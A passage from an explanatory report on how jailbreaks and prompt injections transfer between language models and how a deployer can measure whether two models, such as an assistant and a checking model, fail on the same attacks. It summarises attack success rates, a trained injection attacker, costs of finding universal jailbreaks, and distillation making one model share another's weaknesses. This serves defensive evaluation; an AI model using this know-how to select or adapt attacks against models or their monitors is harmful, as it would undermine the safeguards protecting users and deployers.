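The matrix also shows why ranking models by strength isn't enough. Attacks from Qwen succeeded 64% of the time on Llama and 16% on gpt-oss-20B, but attacks from gpt-oss-120B succeeded 46% of the time on Llama and 72% on gpt-oss-20B. Differences in strength alone wouldn't produce this reversal. It probably occurs because the two gpt-oss models come from one developer and share weaknesses that Llama doesn't have. Attacks from gpt-oss-20B also succeeded much more often on gpt-oss-120B (24%) than attacks from Llama (6%) or Qwen (2%)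 did.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also took the 40 attacks that had drawn the most harmful answers from gpt-oss-120B and replayed them word for word on five closed models. At the same threshold, 90% worked on GPT-4o mini, 70% on GPT-5, 70% on Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI also made gpt-oss, so only the Gemini and Claude figures measure transfer between developers. Google's model stopped no more of these attacks than OpenAI's own GPT-5, while Anthropic's models stopped most of them.

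Forty attacks are too few to distinguish between models with similar transfer rates. The true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82% for Gemini and from about 9% to 32% for Opus, but those ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the two is probably real. The choice of threshold matters more than the small sample. If only a score of 5 counts, meaning a detailed guide that a novice could follow, the rate falls from 70% to 17.5% on GPT-5 and from 70% to 22.5% on Gemini. Two studies with different thresholds could report very different transfer rates for the same models and attacks.

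Another problem is that the team scored the answers with gpt-oss-120B, the same model on which the search had found these 40 attacks, and no human checked the scores. This could make the absolute rates too high or too low, but it shouldn't affect the comparison between Gemini and Claude much, because the same model judged both.

### Newer models and a trained attacker

The models in the 2026 matrix are already old. Reflection, a developer of open models, says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that Gray Swan has repeated the injection contest several times, most recently in August 2026, so developers have had plenty of time to train against the attacks from earlier rounds. The first contest gives a hint of how much that can help. Its organisers also ran the collected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest, and 16% of them worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.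 Gemini 2.5 Pro was at a disadvantage because 344 of the attacks had already worked on it, but even if all 344 worked again, so did 37% of the others.

Reflection's report covers newer models but tests only one attack. Its team planted the same message, posing as the user, in hundreds of agent tasks and ran them on 11 open models. On one of its two sets of tasks, the attack succeeded 43.4% of the time on the weakest model and 32.5% on gpt-oss-120B, but less than 1% on five of the others. It succeeded 17.9% of the time on DeepSeek V4 Flash and never in 949 tries on its successor, V4.1 Flash. So two versions of one developer's model can differ more than models from different developers do, at least against a well-known attack.

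A short instruction to ignore commands in retrieved material also cut the rate on the weakest model from 43.4% to 1.1%. A transfer rate measured without such an instruction may be a poor estimate of the rate for a deployer who uses one.

New models have not clearly solved the problem. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried the same well-known message on six models, and it never worked on five of them. They then ran an attacker model, which they had trained against several of OpenAI's models, ending with GPT-5.6-Terra, on 560 test cases with ten tries at each. The table gives the share of single tries that worked and the share of cases in which at least one of the ten tries worked.

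| Target | Developer | Single tries | Cases beaten within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (last training target) | OpenAI | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | OpenAI | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | OpenAI | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | Google | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | Z.ai | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | Meta | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with an added defence | Alibaba | 49.0% | 87.1% |
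| DeepSeek-v4-flash | DeepSeek | 71.4% | 95.4% |

The attacker trained only against OpenAI's models, but it succeeded less often on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol than on any model from another developer. It succeeded more often on the Qwen and DeepSeek models than on the last model it trained against. These results suggest that a deployer using GPT-5.6-Terra would have gained very little protection from this attacker by adding DeepSeek's model as a second check.

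The attacker model wrote new text for every case, so these percentages aren't transfer rates in the sense used so far. The model's skill at writing injections carried over, which a table of fixed attacks would not show. Yin and colleagues did not test any Claude models, so the results can't show whether Anthropic's apparent advantage in the other studies would hold here.

On Gemini, 6.6% of single tries worked, and 21.8% of cases were broken within ten tries. If every case had been equally easy, ten tries would have broken about half of them. The successes were instead concentrated in a minority of vulnerable cases, and this kind of variation in difficulty makes separate models fail on the same cases.

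An attacker can also improve on its initial transfer rate by training against the second model. When the team trained the attacker further against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, the share of cases it won within ten tries rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Its share on the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, rose from 22.0% to 73.9% without any training on that version. A low transfer rate onto a second model therefore applies only to an attacker who has never tried to beat that model. Reflection's report raises a similar problem with automated tests, including one it commissioned from Gray Swan. The attacker in that test had trained against Claude models, so its results could be misleading for comparing models.

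### The spread in strength

Two more reports compare the strength of models without measuring transfer.

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, gives the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and ran the same attacks on four models. Universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to find, while the two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted attacks up to the estimated $14,000 mentioned earlier. For Grok, an attack that worked in every field cost $58 to find, and one for hacking alone cost $24.

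*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the toolkit produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models, and none met the threshold on the two stronger ones. This fits the finding that attacks on weak models rarely work on strong ones. But the threshold is so high that a jailbreak that worked on half of all requests to Claude would not have counted. We also can't tell from these results whether the same attack would work on both strong models, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for either that it could compare.

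The dollar figures are best treated as a ranking. They measure the cost of finding a jailbreak with FAR.AI's own tools, and FAR.AI notes that an expert could find many more. They also apply only to universal jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of those in this test, but the trained injection attacker still succeeded against it in 7.3% of cases.

Even the ranking can depend on how many turns an attack lasts. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran an average of about 466 attacks per model in which the attacker could adjust over several turns.

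| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Nova 2 Lite was much weaker than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro on single prompts, but it was the strongest of all 15 models in longer conversations. A deployer who wanted the stronger model as a checker would therefore choose differently depending on whether it used the single-prompt or the longer-conversation results.

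Cisco's results don't show that these models complement each other, though this kind of pattern could have that effect, as in the earlier example where one model was vulnerable to role-play and the other to rare languages. In the longer conversations, the attacker adjusted to each model, so the models didn't receive the same inputs, and Cisco doesn't report whether a conversation that jailbroke one would have jailbroken another. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the instructions and filters that a finished product would have.

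Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 88.3% of the time with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on. The organisers of the 2026 injection contest switched reasoning off for 10 of their 13 models to compare them fairly with models that don't reason. If a deployer runs one of those 10 with reasoning on, the contest's matrix doesn't show how it would perform.

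## Why different developers' models share weaknesses

A deployer who knows why attacks transfer between models can better guess whether they will transfer between two models that nobody has tested together.

### Strong attacks and similar models

A language model converts each prompt into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, and computes its answer from them. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested whether jailbreaks transfer better between models with similar representations. The study used 20 open models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and combined 33 kinds of jailbreak with 313 harmful requests. Each model answered all 10,329 resulting prompts ten times, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the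 harmful request. An attack's strength on a model was the average of its ten scores, and the attack succeeded if the highest was at least 0.5.

To compare two models, the team gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. They chose harmless prompts so that the comparison wouldn't depend on how a model had learned to refuse.

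An attack's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another, and predicted it better when the models were more similar. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, but some pairs with low similarity had strong transfer, so low similarity doesn't guarantee that attacks won't transfer. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. All 20 models came from three developers, so many of the most similar pairs were probably versions of one developer's model.

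The team measured transfer as the probability that an attack that succeeded on the second model had been stronger on the first model than an attack that failed on the second. Differences in overall strength affect this measure much less than they affect ordinary transfer rates, so the result is reasonable evidence that similar models are vulnerable to the same attacks.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied four small open models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, and their work helps explain why strength matters. For each model, they generated 10,000 suffixes of the kind that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. They then looked at the model's refusal direction, which is its average representation of harmful prompts minus its average representation of harmless ones. The further a prompt lies in this direction, the more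 likely the model is to refuse it.

Suffixes that worked on many requests were mainly those that pushed the representation far from refusal. Requests that activated the refusal direction only weakly were easier to jailbreak. Whether two requests had similar meanings made little difference. Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to break, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than the other way round, as in the injection contests. This is plausibly because a suffix strong enough for the harder model pushes further than the easier one requires.

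Attacks that look different may work in a similar way inside a model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, found that a correction extracted from one class of jailbreaks also made other, dissimilar classes less effective. If many jailbreaks use the same mechanism, two models that seem vulnerable to different styles of attack may share more weaknesses than their test results suggest.

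### Learning from another model's answers

Similar models might share weaknesses for some other reason, such as a common source of training data. To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues made models more similar through distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained to imitate another (the teacher). They trained three students, each from a different family than its teacher, on the teacher's answers to about 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included 5,120 of each student's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse.

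The students' representations became more like their teachers', with the similarity score rising from 0.28 to 0.42 in the pair that changed most, a Gemma teacher and a Qwen student. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then did better on the teacher in all three pairs, and so did new attacks that the team made using the trained student. The extra refusals complicate this a little, because if they made a student harder to jailbreak, only the most powerful attacks would still have counted as strong on it, and those would have done better on the teacher anyway.

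If the result holds more widely, a model trained on a rival model's answers can acquire some of the rival's weaknesses even if the training data contains nothing harmful. This fits Zou and colleagues' suspicion that their suffixes worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT. An attacker could use the same method to make an open model resemble the one a deployer uses, so a low transfer rate from today's open models may not last. But three pairs and one training set-up are too few to estimate how much distillation would matter between large commercial models.

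How often jailbreaks transfer also depends on the type of attack. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), the later conference version of the study, reports that attacks asking the model to play a character transferred far more often than attacks written in a cipher. The paper's explanation is that models represent ordinary language in similar ways but each handle ciphers differently. Another possible reason is that some of the smaller models couldn't decode the cipher, so the attack would have failed even without safeguards. Either way, a deployer who tests a pair of models mainly with encoded messages could overestimate how well the pair would resist role-play attacks.

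### What a new pretraining run changes

Two models can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks even if one developer trains both on the same data. Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of text and then post-train it, which includes teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Both stages involve random choices, such as the order of the training examples. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these choices affect which jailbreaks work.

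The researchers started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters, from three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 collections of text. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models. Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and any answer that wasn't a refusal counted as a success. They then calculated how closely two models' success rates matched from prompt to prompt, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

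| What the two models have in common | Correlation across prompts | Success on the second model of the first model's most effective prompts, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 93.1% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 91.9% |

The last column covers the 10% of prompts that worked most often on the first model. These prompts worked almost as often on a model trained on different data in a different run.

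The figures are very different for attack templates, which are reusable wrappers for harmful requests. The most effective of 91 templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. An attacker needs only one template that works, and a template that ranks first on one model and third on another may still defeat both. The 27% figure therefore does not mean that the best attack fails in the other 73% of pairs.

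Switching developers brings a new pretraining run and new data, and usually a different architecture and safety training. In these small models, the new run accounted for most of the fall in correlation and the new data for very little. Even when Chang and colleagues repeated one run with the same starting point and order of data, the new models correlated at 0.844 with the original and each other, compared with 0.814 for separate runs. Tiny differences in how processors carry out the calculations were apparently enough to change which jailbreaks worked.

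Data had a larger effect on how often models failed. It accounted for about half of the variation in overall attack success rates (uncertainty range 12% to 70%). A developer's choice of data may therefore make its model more or less resistant to attacks without much changing which attacks work best.

The study doesn't show what different safety training would add, because both models in every pair had learned to refuse from the same examples. The team repeated part of the experiment with other public safety data and found almost the same gap between copies of one run and separate runs, but they again used the same examples for all the models they compared. If two developers train against different attacks, their models' failures could overlap considerably less than 0.779 suggests.

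The results may also not hold for the models that companies sell, which are much larger than the 150-million, 300-million and 1-billion-parameter models in which Chang and colleagues found a similar gap. Their automated judge also missed many refusals, and the team lowered the average success rate from 53% to 28% after auditing its labels. If the judge made the same mistakes on the same prompts for every model, it could have made them all look more alike.

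The figure 0.779 is also the wrong value for r in the joint-failure formula, because it is a correlation between success rates over repeated tries, while r is a correlation between the outcomes of single tries. Suppose half of all prompts work 20% of the time on both models and the other half work 80% of the time on both. The success rates then have a correlation of 1. On single tries, each model fails half the time and both fail 34% of the time, so r is only 0.36. It is lower because chance also affects each answer, and that chance offers less protection once an attacker can try again.

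In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) give a theoretical reason why a new training run fixes some shared failures but not others. If a model fails on an input because of random choices during training, another run on the same data may get it right. But when the data contains nothing relevant to the input, every run is likely to fail. In their example, every model rejects a group of qualified applicants so rare that none appear in the training data. They prove that, in the worst case, only more data can reduce this kind of joint failure.

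The theory concerns simple yes-or-no classifiers, so it applies to language models only by analogy. A new type of jailbreak resembles the missing applicants if no developer has trained against anything like it. Two developers' models would then tend to fail together, even if their training runs had turned out very differently. It would help if one developer had already seen a similar attack and trained its model to resist it.

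### Images that worked on one model only

Some attacks hardly transfer at all. Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, and an attacker with access to a model's internals can search for small changes to a picture that make the model comply with harmful requests. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies from 2024, one by Schaeffer's own team, in which such images jailbroke the models they were made for but almost never any others. This was true even when the researchers had optimised an image against eight models at once. The result was surprising because altered images often transfer between ordinary image classifiers, and text jailbreaks often transfer between language models.

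Gupta and colleagues propose that attacks can transfer when they change a model's input, but generally don't when they change its internal representations directly. They illustrate this with two networks that always give the same answers, although one network's internal numbers are a rotation of the other's. Any change to the input affects both networks' answers equally. Adding a vector δ to the first network's internal numbers changes its output by w·δ, where w is the set of weights that turns those numbers into an answer. Adding the same δ to the second network's internal numbers changes its output by w·(Qδ), where Q is the rotation.

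The two effects match only if the rotation leaves w·δ unchanged. If the rotation is random, the most efficient attack on the first network can push the second in either direction, so its effect there averages zero. The typical size of that effect is 1/√H of the original, where H is the number of internal values. Llama's 8-billion-parameter models have 4,096 of these values at each layer, so the typical effect would be about 1.6% of the original.

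Real models differ by more than a rotation, so the team also ran experiments. Jailbreaks that inserted optimised numbers in place of words hardly ever transferred between independently developed language models, but they did transfer across 13 versions of a single Llama model that the team had fine-tuned (trained further) on different data. Text attacks could also transfer between vision-language models. The team optimised suffixes on two models at a time and tried them on 14 others, where the success rate of a single suffix could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Transfer seemed stronger between models built around the same language model, while sharing an image component made little difference.

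Gupta and colleagues argue that these image attacks didn't transfer because a picture, though an input, behaves more like a change to the model's internal representations. In the models they studied, an adapter converts the picture into numbers that go straight into the language model, and each model's adapter does this differently. When they optimised the attack on the adapter's output, it did transfer. That supports their explanation, though an attacker who can only upload pictures can't choose those numbers directly.

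This is compatible with Angell and colleagues' finding that shared representations help jailbreaks to transfer, because the two teams mean different things by similarity. Angell and colleagues compared which prompts were neighbours, which a rotation doesn't affect, just as turning a map upside down doesn't change which towns are next to each other. The inserted numbers, however, depend on the exact coordinates. Gupta and colleagues found almost unrelated coordinates in pairs of independently developed models, but some of those pairs were very similar on a measure that ignores rotation. Ordinary text attacks can therefore transfer between models whose coordinates differ this much.

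The finding is mildly encouraging for a deployer whose users can upload images. Invisible changes to a picture that jailbreak one model may be unlikely to work on another with a separate image component. However, the evidence comes from small open models with one type of design, and it doesn't cover pictures that contain readable instructions, which both models might follow.

### Do models make the same ordinary mistakes?

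There is more evidence on how often models give the same wrong answers to ordinary questions than on how often they share jailbreaks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, which covered 349 models on Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

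Models from the same company agreed more than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy could matter more than a shared developer. In the team's statistical model of the Helm data, agreement rises by about 13 points when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, it rises by about 5 points. A deployer who chooses the two most accurate models from different developers may therefore get a pair that makes unusually similar mistakes.

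On Helm, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. We can't tell from this whether one was built from the other, but a deployer who paid for both would have gained almost no variety in their mistakes.

These figures show how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, which matters for an ensemble that looks for matching answers. They don't show how often both models fail, which is what a deployer needs to know about jailbreaks.

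Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the sizes and directions of errors instead. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the estimate minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. The average correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He concluded that the three models behave much like a single forecaster with some noise.

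That conclusion goes too far, because errors measured against the same outcomes can be strongly correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two models gave random, unrelated probabilities centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happened. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, higher than that of any pair in the study. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3, but the same effect would raise those figures too, so the earlier research probably measured errors in another way. The models may well share biases, since all three overestimated how often events would happen, but a correlation of 0.77 doesn't show how strongly they share them.

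### How much agreement should we expect?

As in the forecasting example, a researcher who says that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much they would agree if they were independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the choice of baseline can determine the conclusion. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the paper on leaderboard errors, whose data the new paper re-examines.

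A simple baseline for how often two models agree uses only their accuracies. If the models are right with probabilities p1 and p2, and independently of each other, they are both right or both wrong with probability p1·p2 + (1−p1)(1−p2). But as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software, differences in difficulty between questions make even unrelated models agree more than this. When Jo and colleagues added an estimate of each question's difficulty to the baseline, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

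The estimates of question difficulty came from the models' own answers, so low excess agreement doesn't prove that the models are independent. When the team used only OpenAI's models, they seemed to show almost no excess agreement, because the method counts a question as hard if every model gets it wrong. Adding models from other companies, some of which answered those questions correctly, revealed the OpenAI models' shared mistakes. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement.

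The same issue affects jailbreak studies. Chang and colleagues found that failures correlated more strongly between copies of one run than between separate runs on the same data. The gap was 0.210, and it widened to 0.525 when they removed the average effect of each template and each harmful request from 1,212 of their prompts. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the correlation between separate runs was then at most about 0.48. Much of the original agreement between separate runs therefore came from templates and requests that affected all the models in a similar way.

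If 6% of a realistic set of attacks defeat both models, that figure stays the same whichever baseline a researcher prefers. The baseline matters when the deployer wants to reduce it. Replacing one of the models with a different developer's could help if the two fail together because they learned from the same material. It will help much less if the attacks are hard for any current model to resist, and the deployer may then do better to limit what the system can do once an attack succeeds.

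### Judging a pair before testing it

The table lists what a deployer might know about two models and how far it supports a guess about whether they will fail together.

| What the deployer knows | What it suggests | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Both come from one pretraining run | Nearly the same jailbreaks will work | Tested on models of up to 1 billion parameters |
| One learned from the other's answers | More attacks will transfer | Tested on three pairs of open models |
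| They represent harmless prompts similarly | More attacks will transfer | Tested on 20 open models |
| They come from one developer | More attacks will probably transfer | Tested in contests, but hard to separate from similar strength |
| Both are highly capable | They may fail on more of the same inputs | Tested for ordinary mistakes, inferred for jailbreaks |
| They used different pretraining text | Little extra difference in which jailbreaks work | Tested on 1-billion-parameter models |
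| They have separate image components | Optimised images will rarely transfer | Tested on small open models |
| Their developers trained them against different attacks | Fewer shared failures | Inferred |

The last row may matter most to someone choosing between large developers, but it has the least evidence behind it. Developers rarely publish the attacks they train against, so a deployer would usually have to infer such a difference from test results. The deployer also can't compare the internal representations of most commercial models, because it has no access to them.

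Looking for a common origin is more realistic. A deployer can ask each vendor which base model its product uses and whether the developer trained it on another model's answers. These questions are especially worth asking about a smaller company's model, which may be a fine-tuned version of someone else's.

If a vendor won't say which base model its product uses, the jailbreaks that work on it may provide a clue. Chang and colleagues measured how often each of 50 randomly chosen jailbreak prompts succeeded against a model. Those success rates were enough to identify another model from the same pretraining run, among 75 candidates, 98% of the time. They tested this only on models with the same kind of post-training, and heavy fine-tuning could disguise a model's origin. An unusually close match is therefore a good reason to suspect that two products share a base model, but a poor match doesn't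 rule it out.

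## Testing whether two chosen models fail together

Published transfer matrices can give a deployer a starting estimate, but they rarely cover its two models and don't include its own instructions and filters. To measure the overlap, the deployer can send the same attacks to both models and count how many defeat each model and how many defeat both. Most mistakes happen when the deployer chooses the attacks and decides what counts as a success.

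### Choosing the harms and the attacks

The appliance company should first write down the outcomes it wants to prevent, precisely enough that two people reading the same conversation would agree whether one had occurred. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to turn their usage rules into requirements for the system and to state which attackers they have in mind. For example, the company could turn "Customers may not claim refunds they aren't owed" into "the assistant must not issue a refund without a matching order, regardless of any instructions in a customer's message or on a receipt".

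If the company skips this step, it may test requests that harm nobody. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten prompts about political activities that an earlier jailbreak study had treated as forbidden. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the prompts, and for two it clearly would not have. When both models answer a harmless question, a careless tester will record a joint failure, which makes the models look more alike than they are.

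Next, the company needs a held-out set of attacks, which nobody has used to train either model or to adjust the company's own system. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI institutes called NAAIMES, suggests keeping test questions private because a model may score better on material it saw in training. The guidance doesn't cover adversarial testing, but jailbreaks raise the same problem. If only B's developer has trained against a published set, B will resist those attacks but could still fall to a new one that also defeats A.

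The set should include failed attacks as well as successful ones, since keeping only the successes distorts the correlation. The company should also record where each attack came from. If its testers developed every attack against A, the company would learn little about attacks designed for B.

### Running the models as customers will meet them

Both models should receive the same inputs and run with the instructions, filters, tools and reasoning settings that the finished product will use. Each should also do the job it will have in that product. If B will screen customers' messages before A answers them, the test should count how often B lets attacks through, not how often they would work on B as an assistant.

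The company should log which version of each model replied. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of test cases, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field naming the model that had replied. The older version also answered 79% of the dangerous cases in one collection and 32% in another, so a tester who missed the switch could have mistaken its effect for a difference between the collections.

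Each attack needs several runs, because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how much answers vary). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests produced different outcomes in different runs. Even at temperature zero, which should remove nearly all the variation, 5% to 12% did, though inconsistent grading caused some of that. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each without a jailbreak. By the stricter of their graders, the model gave a harmful answer to half of them at least once.

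A fair test gives an attacker the same number of tries against each model. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that compared the best of 392 answers under one attack with a single answer under another. If each try has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 392 will work 98% of the time, so the first attack would look far stronger even if both were equally effective per try.

If B can block A's answer, an attack succeeds only when both models fail on the same try. Counting every attack that beats each model at least once in repeated tries can therefore overstate the risk. Suppose an attack works half the time on each model and the company tries it five times. There is a 94% chance that each model fails at least once, but a 76% chance that both fail on the same try at least once. To estimate joint failure on a single try, the company can multiply the two success rates for each attack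 and average the results across attacks. An attack that works in three of five runs on A and two of five on B counts as 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24 of a joint failure.

### Grading the answers

The grader shouldn't know which model wrote each answer. The company can remove the models' names, shuffle the answers and apply the same criteria to all. If an AI model does the grading, it should ideally come from neither developer, because models can favour their own output. NAAIMES also recommends checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

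How answers are graded can affect the results more than which models are tested. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase, but 2.7% when a grading model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. They read 50 answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. If both of the company's models did this, the refusal-phrase method would count a joint failure every time.

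A grader that is equally accurate on two models can also rank them wrongly. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each one's answers correctly. Its errors are mostly missed successful attacks on one model and mostly false alarms on the other, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%.

Some AI graders refuse to grade certain answers. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader from another developer judged 167 of those to be successful attacks. The company should therefore send any answer a grader refuses to another grader or a person instead of counting it as safe.

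### A worked example

Suppose the company has 1,000 attacks and, for simplicity, runs each once on both models. Of these, 100 beat A, 80 beat B and 40 beat both.

| | Beats B | Doesn't beat B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats A | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Doesn't beat A | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

If the models failed independently, 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 8 attacks would beat both. The actual number is five times that. B fails on 40% of the attacks that beat A, and A fails on 50% of those that beat B. Rearranging the joint-failure formula gives the correlation:

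r = (0.04 − 0.10 × 0.08) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 0.39

With these failure rates, r could be at most 0.88, which would happen if every attack that beat B also beat A.

Yang proposes converting the observed rate of joint failure into the number of independent models that would produce it, which a deployer may find easier to interpret. This number is the logarithm of the joint failure rate divided by the logarithm of the models' average failure rate (the geometric mean, √(0.10 × 0.08) here). Two independent models score 2. This pair scores 1.33, and the lowest possible score at these failure rates is 1.05.

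Using a second model still helps. If both must approve, 4% of the attacks succeed, compared with 8% for B alone, so the company would halve its successful attacks. If the models failed independently, it would have cut them tenfold.

### How much the numbers could be off

With 1,000 independent attacks, the 95% ranges are about 3% to 5.4% for the joint failure rate, 31% to 50% for the transfer rate from A to B, and 0.30 to 0.49 for the correlation. These ranges account only for chance in which attacks were sampled, not for grading errors or for real attackers using different methods.

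The company can't even be sure that B is the stronger model. The two gave different results on 100 attacks, with A alone failing on 60 and B alone on 40. If they were equally strong, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models item by item, as here, rather than by their overall scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that averaging repeated answers reduces the noise further.

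The ranges are too narrow if many attacks are variations on a few templates. Suppose the 1,000 attacks come from 100 templates with ten requests in each, and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The set then carries about as much information as 270 independent attacks, and the ranges should be nearly twice as wide. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases of a question by resampling whole questions, and the company could do the same with templates. It would repeatedly draw 100 templates at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate everything from their attacks to see how much the results vary.

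A test may also find no joint failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent attacks is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. With 1,000 attacks and no joint failures, the true rate could still be about 0.3%.

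That is a serious limitation when both models are strong. If each model fails on 2% of attacks and their failures are independent, both will fail on 0.04% of attacks, so a test with 1,000 attacks would probably find no joint failures. But that result would also be compatible with a joint failure rate more than seven times higher. To bring the upper limit down to 0.04%, the company would need to run about 7,500 independent attacks with no joint failures.

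The company can save money by sending every attack to A and only the successful ones to B. This gives the joint failure rate, but not B's overall failure rate, so the company can't tell whether the pair is better than B alone.

### A test on models from three developers

Yang ran this kind of test on models acting as judges, which decide whether to allow an action that an AI agent proposes. The test used 560 actions that the judges should have blocked, such as deleting a live database. GPT-5.5 failed to block 55 of them, and Claude Opus failed to block 61. If their errors were independent, both models would have failed on about 6 of the same actions. They both failed on 27, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.40.

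Pairs of judges from different developers were hardly better than pairs from one. By Yang's measure, pairs of Claude models were worth 1.22 to 1.32 independent judges, and pairs of GPT-5.5 with a Claude model were worth 1.34 to 1.44. Yang ran a DeepSeek model on 431 of the actions, and its pairs with each of the other four models were worth 1.26 to 1.34. GPT-5.5's small advantage may come from how its answers were collected, since its records are much less complete. Yang therefore reports no advantage from mixing developers among the pairs with good records. Nobody was adapting attacks to the judges, so results could differ for jailbreaks, but this is direct evidence that models from two developers can overlap almost as much as models from one.

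These figures count an action as missed if the judge referred it to a human, which GPT-5.5 did 47 times. If referrals count as catches, GPT-5.5 missed only 8 actions, and Opus missed 6 of those too. The correlation then falls to 0.25, although the share of GPT-5.5's misses that Opus also missed rises from 49% to 75%. Before testing, the company should decide whether anyone will review referred actions in time.

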